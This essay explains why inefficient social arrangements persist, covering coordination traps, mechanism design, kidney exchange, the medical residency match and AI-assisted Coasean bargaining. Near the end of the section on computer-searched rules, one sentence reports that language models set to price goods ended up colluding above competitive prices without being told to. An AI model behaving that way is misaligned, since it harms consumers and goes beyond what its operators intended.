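# Can advanced planning systems overturn entrenched social arrangements?

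## How a bad arrangement can be stable

Many social arrangements last even though most of the people living under them could do better under another. Examples include the age at which children in one school get their first smartphone and the rules by which a country taxes or votes. Economists, political scientists and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose) have offered several explanations, which differ on what it would take to change such an arrangement. The question has become more practical with the prospect of advanced planning systems, which would predict, search for and propose arrangements far better than present institutions can. Such a system, called a "planner" here, could be a machine, a group of people or a mixture of the two, and what it could change depends on why the old arrangement survives.

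Social media on American campuses is an everyday example. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 college students and real money at stake. The researchers asked TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to switch off their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average answer was $55. It fell to $39 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participants at the university to switch off, so that some presumably would. When the researchers asked about switching off all participants' accounts at once, including the respondent's, the average user was willing to pay $24 to make it happen. The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone was fear of missing out.

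A student can consistently give both answers. The $55 is what the student would have to be paid to leave alone, the $24 is what having everyone leave is worth to the student, and one student's leaving won't make everyone else leave. Standard measures of consumer benefit count only the first amount. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the journal version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that the two platforms they examined, TikTok and Instagram, made students better off by the standard measure but worse off once the calculation included the harm to people who stay away.

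### The basic terms

An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, because the definition doesn't rule out gains from changing course together. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. This standard is demanding, since a reform that helps a million people and costs one person a dollar fails it unless someone repays the dollar.

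Private information is what a person knows that others cannot observe, especially their own values and costs. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the example of farmers who must share the cost of a drainage system. Each has a reason to pretend not to care about the system in order to pay less, so a planner who simply asks them what it is worth to them will get false answers. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the three prizewinners, started the field of mechanism design in the 1960s by studying this kind of problem, which VoxEU (2007) describes as how a planner should decide when a good decision needs information spread among many people.

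A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into a collective outcome, such as an auction or a vote. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, calls mechanism design "game theory run in reverse" because the designer starts with the outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. A mechanism is incentive compatible when reporting the truth is in each participant's interest. The campus experiment used an incentive-compatible mechanism. The researchers told students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those whose earlier answers implied that they would accept. A student's stated price affected whether they received an offer but not how large it was, so exaggerating could only lose them an offer worth taking.

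### Two thresholds

Suppose a large population uses an old file format and someone invents a better one. A format is useful to the extent that other people can open the files, so assume the old format's value to each user equals the share of people who use it. The new format does the job twice as well, so its value is twice the share who use it. If everyone uses the old format, each person gets a value of 1, and someone who switches alone gets almost nothing. If everyone uses the new format, each person gets 2. When a share p has switched, the old format is worth 1 − p and the new one is worth 2p, so switching is better once p passes one third. This threshold is called the critical mass. People who have switched have a reason to go back if the share is below it, and the rest have a reason to switch once the share is above it.

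Suppose farmers each have a well but could share a canal instead. A well is worth 1 to its owner whatever the neighbours do. The canal is worth 1.25p to each farmer who joins, where p is the share of farmers who join. Joining therefore beats keeping the well only when p exceeds four fifths, which is the critical mass.

| Share that has switched | Old format | New format | Own well | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
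| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4/5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

Everyone using the old format is an equilibrium, and so is everyone using the new one. The same is true of the wells and the canal. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant when everyone does better in it than in the alternative, so the new format and the canal are both payoff-dominant. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added another test, risk dominance, which identifies the safer choice for someone unsure what others will do. For two people with the same payoffs, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better on average against a partner equally likely to choose either. The new format has an expected payoff of 1 against such a partner, compared with 0.50 for the old, so it is risk-dominant too. The canal's expected payoff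 is 0.63 and the well's is 1, so the well is risk-dominant even though everyone would do better with the canal.

Van Damme and Carlsson's *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) analyses the canal problem in general form. Stag hunt games are named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The safe action has a fixed payoff x, and the joint action has a payoff that rises with the number who take part, up to 1. Dividing the canal payoffs by 1.25 gives an x of 0.8. With two players, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant whenever x is above one half. In a large group, this threshold depends on how success grows with participation. If it grows in proportion, the threshold under Harsanyi and Selten's test is still near one half. If the project fails unless everyone joins, the threshold falls towards zero as the group grows, and almost any safe alternative,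 however poor, becomes risk-dominant.

Van Damme and Carlsson question the argument that sensible people would choose the canal because all of them can see that it is better. The argument is that they would persuade one another if they could talk, so they should reach the same conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person, and they test the intuition with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It is an equilibrium for both of you to accept, and you both do better than if you both decline, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

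The hesitation can also be derived from small errors in what players observe. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), two players each see the payoffs with a small error. For some readings, the safe action is best whatever the other player does. A player whose reading falls just outside that range has to allow that the other's fell inside it, and so also plays safe. The same reasoning then applies to readings slightly further out. A parallel argument extends the range for the joint action, starting from readings at which that action is best regardless. As the errors shrink, the two ranges meet at the point where risk dominance switches from one action to the other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) reaches the same criterion for simple two-action games by modelling a population that drifts towards whatever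 is working and keeps making random mistakes. Attitudes to risk can change the result, though. In the model of *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), sufficiently risk-seeking agents end up at the better equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse agents at the safer one.

These results come from theory about stylised games, and experiments on critical mass are the better guide to what real groups do. But even in theory, the planner's task differs with how confident people must be that others will switch. Someone who thinks others are as likely as not to adopt the new format should adopt it. Convincing every farmer that three quarters of them would join the canal would have changed nothing, because at that share the canal's payoff is 0.94 and the well's is still 1.

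### Three situations that look alike

The format and the canal are both coordination traps. A coordination trap is an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another the same people could sustain, and people stay in it only because they expect others to stay. Once they have moved to the better equilibrium, nobody has to enforce it, because anyone who goes back alone ends up worse off.

Smartphones for children may be a real example of a bad but stable arrangement. Parents in Austin, Texas, started Wait Until 8th in 2017 after many of them said they wanted to delay giving their children smartphones but expected this to be difficult. Parents who sign the pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed, and their names stay hidden until then, so a parent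 risks nothing by signing before enough others have. The campaign had more than 130,000 pledges by October 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many parents kept them.

A prisoner's dilemma looks similar from outside, because there too everyone would prefer a different outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example with hats. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's cap, and would most like to have both. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each ends with 2, and if both keep their caps, each ends with 1. If only one gives a cap away, the giver ends with 0 and the other with 3. Whatever Rose does, Bill gains 1 by keeping his cap, and the same holds for Rose, so the only equilibrium is no swap. Reassurance doesn't help, because Bill would have just as much reason to keep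 his cap even if he were certain that Rose would give him hers.

Meeting again can help. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas in real life are repeated, or involve reputations or enforceable contracts. A threat to stop cooperating can then make cooperation an equilibrium, which makes the dilemma more like a coordination trap. But repetition also creates many equilibria, some of them lopsided. With payoffs like those of the caps, one player can cooperate two times in three, demand full cooperation in return, and average 2⅓ while the other averages 1⅓. The exploited player may accept this because it is still better than the 1 that comes from mutual refusal.

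Conflicts of interest can keep a bad arrangement stable because some people would lose from the change. The same essay gives the example of two friends choosing between two pubs. Meeting at the Xavier is worth 20 to Alice and 10 to Bob, meeting at the Yggdrasil is worth 10 to Alice and 20 to Bob, and spending the evening apart, each at their favourite, is worth 2 to each. If they always meet at the Xavier, moving to the Yggdrasil would leave Alice 10 worse off. No Pareto improvement is available, and neither friend is confused about what to expect. If they are drinking apart, meeting at either pub would be better for both, but they may still fail to meet because each is holding out for their favourite.

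Real cases mix the three. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus. The other 40 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users would gain nothing from a shutdown. When asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users preferred a world without it. A shutdown also might not hold by itself. About 70 percent of users still valued their own access when the network was smaller, so some students would have had a reason to return, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment did not measure how much the first person to return would gain if no one else on campus were using the platform.

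### Adviser, negotiator, authority

A planner can occupy three different positions. As an adviser, it predicts and proposes, and people do as they like. That may be enough to escape a coordination trap if people believe the advice and believe that the others do too. Advice does little for Bill and Rose, who already know that swapping would be better. A good design doesn't remove the need to shift expectations either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a mechanism with an excellent equilibrium may also have poor ones, and that participants might settle in one of those.

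A negotiator acts for particular individuals, collecting conditional promises and arranging compensation. Wait Until 8th does a small part of this work. Conflicts of interest call for compensation, and the campus figures suggest some room for it. The average TikTok user would pay for a shutdown, so those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose. But those who gain would first have to admit how much the shutdown was worth to them, and since only they know, each has a reason not to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even superintelligent bargainers can fail to agree when several good agreements exist and each side prefers a different one. Reasonable standards of fairness recommend different agreements, so the parties would also have to bargain over which standard to use, and could fail in the same way. The article allows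 that sufficiently reasonable parties might reach a common standard through argument, but finds no guarantee of it.

An authority can enforce a change by fining Bill for keeping his cap, closing the old format, or overriding Alice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that English villages enclosed open fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because only the French required unanimity. It also suggests that this may explain part of England's faster growth in farm productivity between 1600 and 1800. But an authority may be unable to tell a villager who is bluffing to get a better price from one who would really be ruined, and the same rule would override both.

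The position a planner needs depends on why the arrangement has lasted, and there are four main explanations. On the entrenched-power view, bad arrangements persist because they benefit people who can block change. On the dispersed-knowledge view, a planner cannot have the knowledge needed to improve on arrangements that developed without one. On the costly-bargaining view, the people affected cannot easily strike a deal. On the missing-design view, no one has devised a workable better arrangement or a way to reach it. Much of the evidence for this last view comes from market design, the branch of economics that builds working auctions and matching systems. Each view can be true of different institutions, and whichever applies, impossibility theorems limit what any mechanism can achieve. A planner confined to giving advice could do the most where the missing-design view is correct.

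## The view that no one has designed anything better

On this view, a bad arrangement lasts because no one has designed a workable alternative. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, tried to explain why a society full of intelligent people leaves obvious improvements unmade, without assuming that anyone is wicked or stupid. One of his three causes is that the person who decides may gain little from deciding well. A scientist could run a large study to check a colleague's result, for example, but most of the credit would go to the colleague. Another is asymmetric information, where someone knows what the decision-maker needs to know but can't prove it. For example, the owner of a good used car can't say anything that the owner of a bad one wouldn't also say. Yudkowsky gives most weight to the third cause, inferior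 equilibria, which are coordination traps. Sellers stay with a poor classified-ads site because the buyers are there, and the buyers stay because of the sellers. The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier portrayed this sort of failure as a demon in his essay "Meditations on Moloch".

Yudkowsky's main example is babies born with too little working bowel, who have to be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. Among 42 babies who received fish oil after their livers were damaged, four died or needed a transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could supply a fish-oil formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

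Anyone who tried to fix this alone would have run into trouble. A doctor who used an unapproved product could lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on could be sued. A large trial might have settled the question, but a researcher would have struggled to fund one, because prestigious journals prefer discoveries to confirmations and universities hire people who publish in them. An editor who insisted on confirmations would have lost good papers to rival journals. Politicians could have changed the approval rules, but voters hear too many warnings to tell which are true. Most of these people could have acted safely if the others had acted too. One remedy the book mentions is an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it, like the Wait Until 8th pledge.

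The obstacles turned out to be weaker than the list made them seem. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in July 2018, eight months after the book came out, although journals, universities and elections still worked as they had before. A list of interlocking causes doesn't show that a reformer must remove all of them, and Yudkowsky warns that careless critics will find this kind of failure wherever they look. Market design offers better evidence in two cases where people wanted to escape a bad arrangement, failed for years, and succeeded once they had a workable design.

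### Swapping kidneys

About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney transplant at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), and 6,521 living people donated a kidney in 2025. A healthy person can usually live with one kidney, so patients often have a relative willing to give one. But the relative may have the wrong blood type, or the patient may have antibodies that would attack the organ. Until kidney exchanges began, an incompatible relative could do little to help.

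Two such pairs can sometimes solve each other's problem. If Ann's husband has a kidney that suits Carl, and Carl's sister has one that suits Ann, the donors can swap recipients. Everyone involved prefers this to no transplant, so the swap is a Pareto improvement and needs no payment.

Finding the best set of swaps is harder. Suppose a registry holds four incompatible pairs. Donor 1 could give to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 1 or patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to patient 2. If the hospitals treating pairs 1 and 2 arrange a swap, two people get kidneys, but pairs 3 and 4 have nobody left to trade with. A computer that searches the whole pool will instead find the cycle in which donor 2 gives to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 4, and donor 4 to patient 2. Three people get kidneys, though pair 1 is left out.

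A stranger who is willing to give a kidney to anyone, and who is compatible with patient 1, can start a chain among the same four pairs. The stranger gives to patient 1, donor 1 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 4. Donor 4 can then give to someone on the ordinary waiting list, for a total of five transplants.

Chains also reduce the damage when a donor backs out. Nobody can legally force a person to give up a kidney. In a cycle, a donor whose relative has already had a transplant could walk away, and another family would then have given a kidney and received nothing. Surgeons therefore usually perform all the operations in a cycle at once, which means six operations for a cycle of three pairs. In a chain, each pair receives a kidney before giving one. If someone backs out, the next patient misses that transplant but still has a donor to trade with later, so hospitals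 can spread the operations over weeks or months.

Surgeons had arranged occasional kidney swaps since the 1990s. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising them on a larger scale and helped transplant doctors in New England set up a clearing house. The National Kidney Registry, a nationwide clearing house, arranged its first transplant in 2008, reached 5,000 in June 2021 and has since passed 10,000. It arranged 1,744 in 2024 alone, though that is still a small number compared with the waiting list. *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* (2023) reports that one in five American living-donor kidney transplants in 2021 came through paired donation.

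The method needed more than an algorithm. A match can fail because a patient falls ill or a later test finds an incompatibility. In the British scheme, 72 percent of the transplants that the matching identifies go ahead, and 48 percent of registered recipients have had a transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25*. Hospitals also have to send their patients to the pool. A hospital that finds an easy swap among its own patients has a reason to carry it out itself and register only the pairs that are hard to match, which makes the pool worse for everyone. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing such problems would raise the number of American exchange transplants by between 30 and 63 percent.

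Kidney exchanges need legal permission too. A 1984 US law banned the transfer of organs for "valuable consideration", and lawyers worried that receiving another kidney in return might count. In December 2007, Congress clarified that paired donation was legal.

German law prohibited exchange between pairs for much longer, so for most of the time since 2004, patients there could not use a design that already existed. Those who wanted an exchange had to go abroad, according to a Bundestag committee report. Another Bundestag paper records 2,075 kidney transplants in 2024, 632 of them from living donors, and 253 deaths among patients who had joined the waiting list for a kidney. The average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was as long as eight years. Parliament voted to allow exchanges on 26 March 2026 (Max Planck Institute, *Germany legalizes kidney exchange*, 2026), long after Spain and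 Britain had established them. The Bundestag bill provides for a pool of incompatible pairs and adds anonymous donors who name no recipient, the same ingredients as in the American chains.

### Ending the race for young doctors

In the early 1940s, American hospitals competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier, until many students were committing about two years before they graduated. No hospital could stop alone, because it would have lost the best students to the others. According to Alvin Roth, whose histories of the episode are the standard account, medical schools tried to help in 1945 by agreeing not to release transcripts or references before a fixed date.

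The early offers stopped, but a new race began on the date itself. A student with an offer from a second-choice hospital wanted to hold it while waiting to hear from the first choice. Meanwhile, the hospital's other candidates accepted places elsewhere, so hospitals cut the time they gave students to answer. The limit was ten days in 1945, and by 1949 hospitals were rejecting even 12 hours as too long. Everyone could see the problem, and the schools had shown that they could agree on rules and keep them, but they hadn't found rules that worked.

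A clearing house, which placed its first students in 1952, ended the race. Students and hospitals each submitted a ranking, and a fixed procedure used the rankings to match them. The organisers' first draft of the procedure would have penalised students who ranked an ambitious choice first, and the students persuaded them to replace it. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, who did not know about the clearing house, described an equivalent procedure that they called deferred acceptance. Roth noticed the equivalence in 1984.

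In the version where students apply, each student first applies to their top choice. Every hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a hospital may drop someone it was keeping for a new applicant it prefers. The procedure stops when there are no more rejections.

Three students, Ana, Ben and Cai, are applying to three hospitals with one place each. Ana ranks the hospitals City, Hill, Lake. Ben ranks them City, Lake, Hill, and Cai ranks them Lake, City, Hill. City prefers Cai to Ana and Ana to Ben, and Lake prefers Ben to Cai.

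| Round | New applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to City, Cai to Lake | City keeps Ana and rejects Ben; Lake keeps Cai |
| 2 | Ben to Lake | Lake keeps Ben and drops Cai |
| 3 | Cai to City | City keeps Cai and drops Ana |
| 4 | Ana to Hill | Hill keeps Ana, and the match is final |

The result is stable, which means that no student and hospital could both do better by ignoring the match and making a private deal. Ana would prefer City, but City turned her down for someone it liked better, and hospitals only replace a student with one they prefer. The same argument applies to any student who misses a preferred hospital. Students also have no reason to hide an ambitious first choice, because being rejected there doesn't hurt their chances at the next hospital on their list.

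A 1991 comparison by Roth suggests that centralising offers is not enough by itself, and that details of a scheme's design affect whether people stay with it. Roth compared eight matching schemes for new doctors in British regions. The two that produced stable matches both lasted, while four of the six that did not broke down. In some of the failed schemes, students and hospitals had made deals in advance and then listed only each other. The two unstable schemes that survived served small groups in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, where people may have been more reluctant to cheat those they knew. With only eight cases, the evidence is limited.

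The American match has used a version driven by students' applications since 1998, and it offered about 43,000 positions in 2025. It too has needed legal protection. In 2002 a group of residents sued, claiming that the match helped hospitals hold down pay, and in 2004 Congress shielded it from such antitrust claims.

### Searching for rules by computer

The organisers of the match found their procedure by trial and error, and Gale and Shapley found theirs by mathematics. In automated mechanism design, a computer does the search. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) credits Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with first proposing this in 2002. In a simple version, the designer lists the possible outcomes, the private values that each participant might have and how likely those values are. For every combination of values that participants might report, the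 computer sets the probability of each outcome. It looks for the probabilities that best serve the designer's goal on average while keeping the mechanism incentive compatible, which adds a constraint for each possible lie.

This is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely, but it grows very quickly. Ten participants with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations of reports. Researchers have turned to neural networks, which can represent a rule without listing every case. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, give auctions as an example. Theorists worked out more than 40 years ago how a seller can earn the most from a single item, but they have only partly solved the case of two items and two bidders. RegretNet, a system that learns who should get each item and at what price, rediscovers the best auction in cases theorists have solved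 and brings in more revenue than earlier designs in cases they haven't. Its training penalises but does not rule out gains from lying, so the finished auction may be only approximately incentive compatible.

*Social Environment Design* (2024) says that the field's founders hoped for more than better auctions. They expected computers to outperform human designers, handle more kinds of problems, and get around some of the impossibility theorems of economics. The last hope is plausible because such a theorem may rule out a mechanism that works for every possible set of preferences while leaving room for one that suits a particular group.

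Two projects published in 2022 applied machine learning to contested political questions. In one, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The agents differed in skill, and each was rewarded for income and penalized for work. A software planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and divided the revenue equally among the agents. It could observe their trades but not their skill. The agents and the planner learned at the same time, each adjusting to the other, in games that lasted ten tax years.

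In a simpler economy with a single period, the planner arrived at the tax schedule that the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived mathematically. In one version of the richer economy, with four agents, it outperformed Saez's formula by 8 percent on a measure of total welfare and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. It did so even though the agents had learned to lower their tax by moving income between years. But no people took part, and Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the conclusions to the real world.

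*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested its rules on people, who played an investment game in groups of four for real money. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so each player earns most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

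The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as people did, then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win most of these simulated votes. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to use again.

| Rival rule | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Payout in proportion to the player's own contribution | 60.8% |
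| Payout in proportion to the fraction of their coins that the player contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule rewarded people for the fraction of their money they contributed, which helped poorer players, and paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It had no reliable advantage over its closest rival when starting wealth was most unequal. The rule trained on rational players did badly in unequal groups because it gave most of the money to the three poorer players, so the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost. The human referees were 61 former players whom Koster and colleagues trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. The comparison with them is therefore weak evidence of how the AI's rule would do against experts with months to spend on the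 problem.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a successor by much the same team, used a harder task. The study recruited 4,952 people to play a game in which a manager hands out resources from a shared pool. Players keep some of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent, and the pool can run dry. Under equal sharing, free riders drained the pool. Sharing in proportion to what people had returned permanently excluded anyone who once returned nothing. An AI manager learned to exclude such players for a few rounds and then draw them back with a generous offer. In the first experiment, its groups earned about 150 percent more than groups under the best standard rule.

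Koster and colleagues then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that rewards contributors when the pool is low and shares equally when it is nearly full. The simple rule did as well as the AI in a second experiment. A retrained AI earned slightly more in a third, but the players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The preference is hard to interpret because the researchers explained the simple rule in some detail but told players only the AI's goal. Still, if a planner can give people a rule they understand, it doesn't need to stay in charge of applying it.

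Other recent systems relax some of the assumptions of earlier ones. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) starts with no information about how participants behave and infers their hidden traits while it sets incentives. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model writes and revises hospital policies as short, readable programs, and a simulation scores each one after healthcare providers have adapted to it. But *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that automated design still mostly assumes clearly stated preferences, a fixed list of possible actions and a fairly stable environment, conditions that few political disputes meet. Participants can also use AI themselves. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of 60 years of the subject,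 reports that language models assigned to set prices ended up above the competitive level without being told to collude.

A more basic limit is that a computer searches only the kinds of rule its designers have described to it. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that auctions, markets, firms and other familiar institutions are a small sample of the possible ones. They all developed among humans, who can't copy a skill from one person to another and who each remain one person for life. Software agents have neither limitation. Gurney demonstrates this with a simulation in which agents copy a route-planning skill. In one version each copy becomes an independent supplier, in another the original owner rents the skill out, and in a third the copy inherits some of the original's duties. The agents do the same work in all three, but different parties own the skill, owe the work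 and receive the payment.

The simulation shows that these arrangements are coherent enough to run. Gurney says it has no bearing on whether they are efficient or would survive self-interested behaviour, and accepts that a wider search might keep returning to existing institutions. The argument is also weaker for human society than for software, because it gives a reason to expect new institutions where participants have new abilities, and people's abilities haven't changed in that way.

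### Who wanted the change

Critics can object that these successes are a biased sample. Economists tend to get to redesign a market when its participants are already unhappy with it, and few powerful groups stood to lose from either reform. Hospitals disliked the race for young doctors as much as students did, and patients, donors and surgeons all gain from a kidney exchange. The residents who sued over their pay had the clearest complaint about the match, and Congress overrode them. In the disputes over Boston's school hours and New York's road toll, by contrast, a design was ready, but the people who expected to lose from it fought back.

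The German case suggests that even a reform without an obvious loser can take decades. The Bundesärztekammer, the national doctors' association, had been pressing for improvements in living donation since 2003, according to its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *Neuregelung der Lebendorganspende im TPG* (2026). The resistance that remained in 2026 was partly ethical. A motion in the Bundestag welcomed closed cycles of pairs but opposed donations from anonymous donors who name no recipient, on the ground that these could lead to a trade in organs. *Germany legalizes kidney exchange* (2026), in the newsletter Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients, reports that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens voted for the law anyway, but that regular exchanges would need further steps. A faster matching algorithm would not have brought the vote forward.

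The objection narrows the missing-design view but does not refute it. American medical schools and hospitals wanted to end their race, yet failed for six years until they had a procedure that worked. Kidney exchange also shows that willing people may not find a good design quickly. The first successful kidney transplant from a living donor took place in 1954. The idea of exchanging donors between incompatible pairs appeared in print only in 1986, and another 18 years passed before Roth, Sönmez and Ünver published their method, although the swap is simple. A planner that could search thousands of occupations, public services and local markets with little effort might find more cases like this, where the people involved would accept a better arrangement as soon as someone showed it to them.

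## The view that reaching agreement costs too much

Transplant patients and young doctors lacked a workable design. In other cases the better arrangement is obvious, but the people affected don't adopt it because agreeing on it would cost them more than it is worth. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. In a 1960 article, the British economist Ronald Coase asked what would happen without transaction costs, and other economists named his answer the Coase theorem.

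Suppose the fumes from a workshop do $300 of harm a month to a neighbour, and a filter to remove them costs $200 a month. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the workshop will fit the filter, since paying the neighbour to put up with the fumes would cost at least $300. If the law lets the workshop pollute, the neighbour can offer it $250 a month to fit the filter, which leaves each of them $50 better off. The workshop fits the filter in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it. If the filter cost $400 and the workshop could afford to pay for its pollution, the fumes would continue under either law, although a neighbour with a right to clean air would receive at least $300 for putting up with them.

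Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, gives the usual statement of the theorem: if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs, rational people will reach the best allocation of resources on their own. These conditions are hard to meet, because the workshop and the neighbour must be able to find out what the filter and the fumes cost, and each must keep to the deal. The neighbour must also have $250 a month to spare. A poorer neighbour might suffer as much but be unable to pay, and then the workshop would install the filter only if the law favoured the neighbour.

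Now suppose making and policing the agreement costs $120 a month. The filter's net benefit is only $100, so the deal isn't worth making. The fumes continue if the workshop has the right to pollute, but stop if the neighbour has a right to clean air, because the workshop can fit a filter without negotiating with anyone. Or suppose the fumes drift over 100 households and cost each $3. Few people would spend an evening organising 99 neighbours to save $3, and each household would rather the others paid. Easier communication would help with the organising, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to let others pay.

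### An agent for every household

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could make such deals easy for millions of people. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In Krier's view, governments impose blunt rules because the people affected have had no easy way to find one another, state exact terms and enforce a deal. A personal AI agent, a program that acts on its owner's preferences, could do all of this in a fraction of a second.

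In one of the essay's examples, a delivery truck's shortest route runs down a residential street. An agent acting for a family whose child has asthma quotes a high price for letting diesel vehicles through, and the truck's agent compares the street's total price with the cost of a detour. If each of the street's 40 households asks for 5 cents and the detour would cost $4, the truck pays $2 and drives through. If the family with the asthmatic child asks for $3 instead, the total rises to $4.95 and the truck takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero or below, whereas a ban on diesel vehicles would treat all these journeys alike.

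With the same numbers, a family with no asthmatic child could abuse the system by asking for $2 instead of 5 cents. The total would be $3.95, which the truck's operator would still pay. If two families tried this, the total would be $5.90, the truck would take the detour, and the whole street would lose its fee.

Krier deals with this problem in another example, where a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's consent. The homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly. Overstating their minimum might prevent the deal, and it wouldn't raise their payment if the deal went through, because everyone receives the same price.

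That depends on how the club sets the common price. Suppose five homeowners would accept $10,000, $12,000, $15,000, $18,000 and $40,000, a total of $95,000. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same payment, the developer has to pay each of them $40,000, or $200,000 in total. A developer willing to pay only $150,000 would refuse, although that sum would cover all five minimums with $55,000 to spare. If the developer would pay $250,000, the fifth homeowner can claim a minimum of $49,000 and get it. The argument for honesty works for the other four, whose answers don't set the price. The club could save the $150,000 deal by paying each owner the amount they entered, but then all five would have a reason to overstate their minimums, and theorems about private information show that this problem gets worse in large groups.

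Krier proposes two further ways to deal with holdouts. People who persistently name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay an "option fee", a regular charge set as a percentage of the price they claim. The fee is modeled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, under which owners declare what their property is worth and pay tax on that figure. At 1 percent a year, someone who claimed $10 million in order to block a building would owe $100,000 annually. A group that vetoed a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants facing higher rents. Those people's own agents would add up the loss.

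Both charges would discourage bluffing, but they would fall equally on someone who really valued their view at $10 million. They would also change what the homeowners own, because a right to refuse is worth less if using it costs money. Somebody with authority over the holdouts would have to impose the charges, so this remedy for the club's main weakness would not be voluntary, even if the club itself is.

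Krier compares basic agents for poor people to public defenders and suggests that governments could pay for them with vouchers, as Sweden does for schools. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to spend as they liked. Ten thousand residents of a poor district could then instantly form a coalition and quote a polluting factory a single price. For some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, people would have equal votes instead of bidding with money. The vouchers would do more to equalise people's representation than their buying power, though, and Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply because they need cash.

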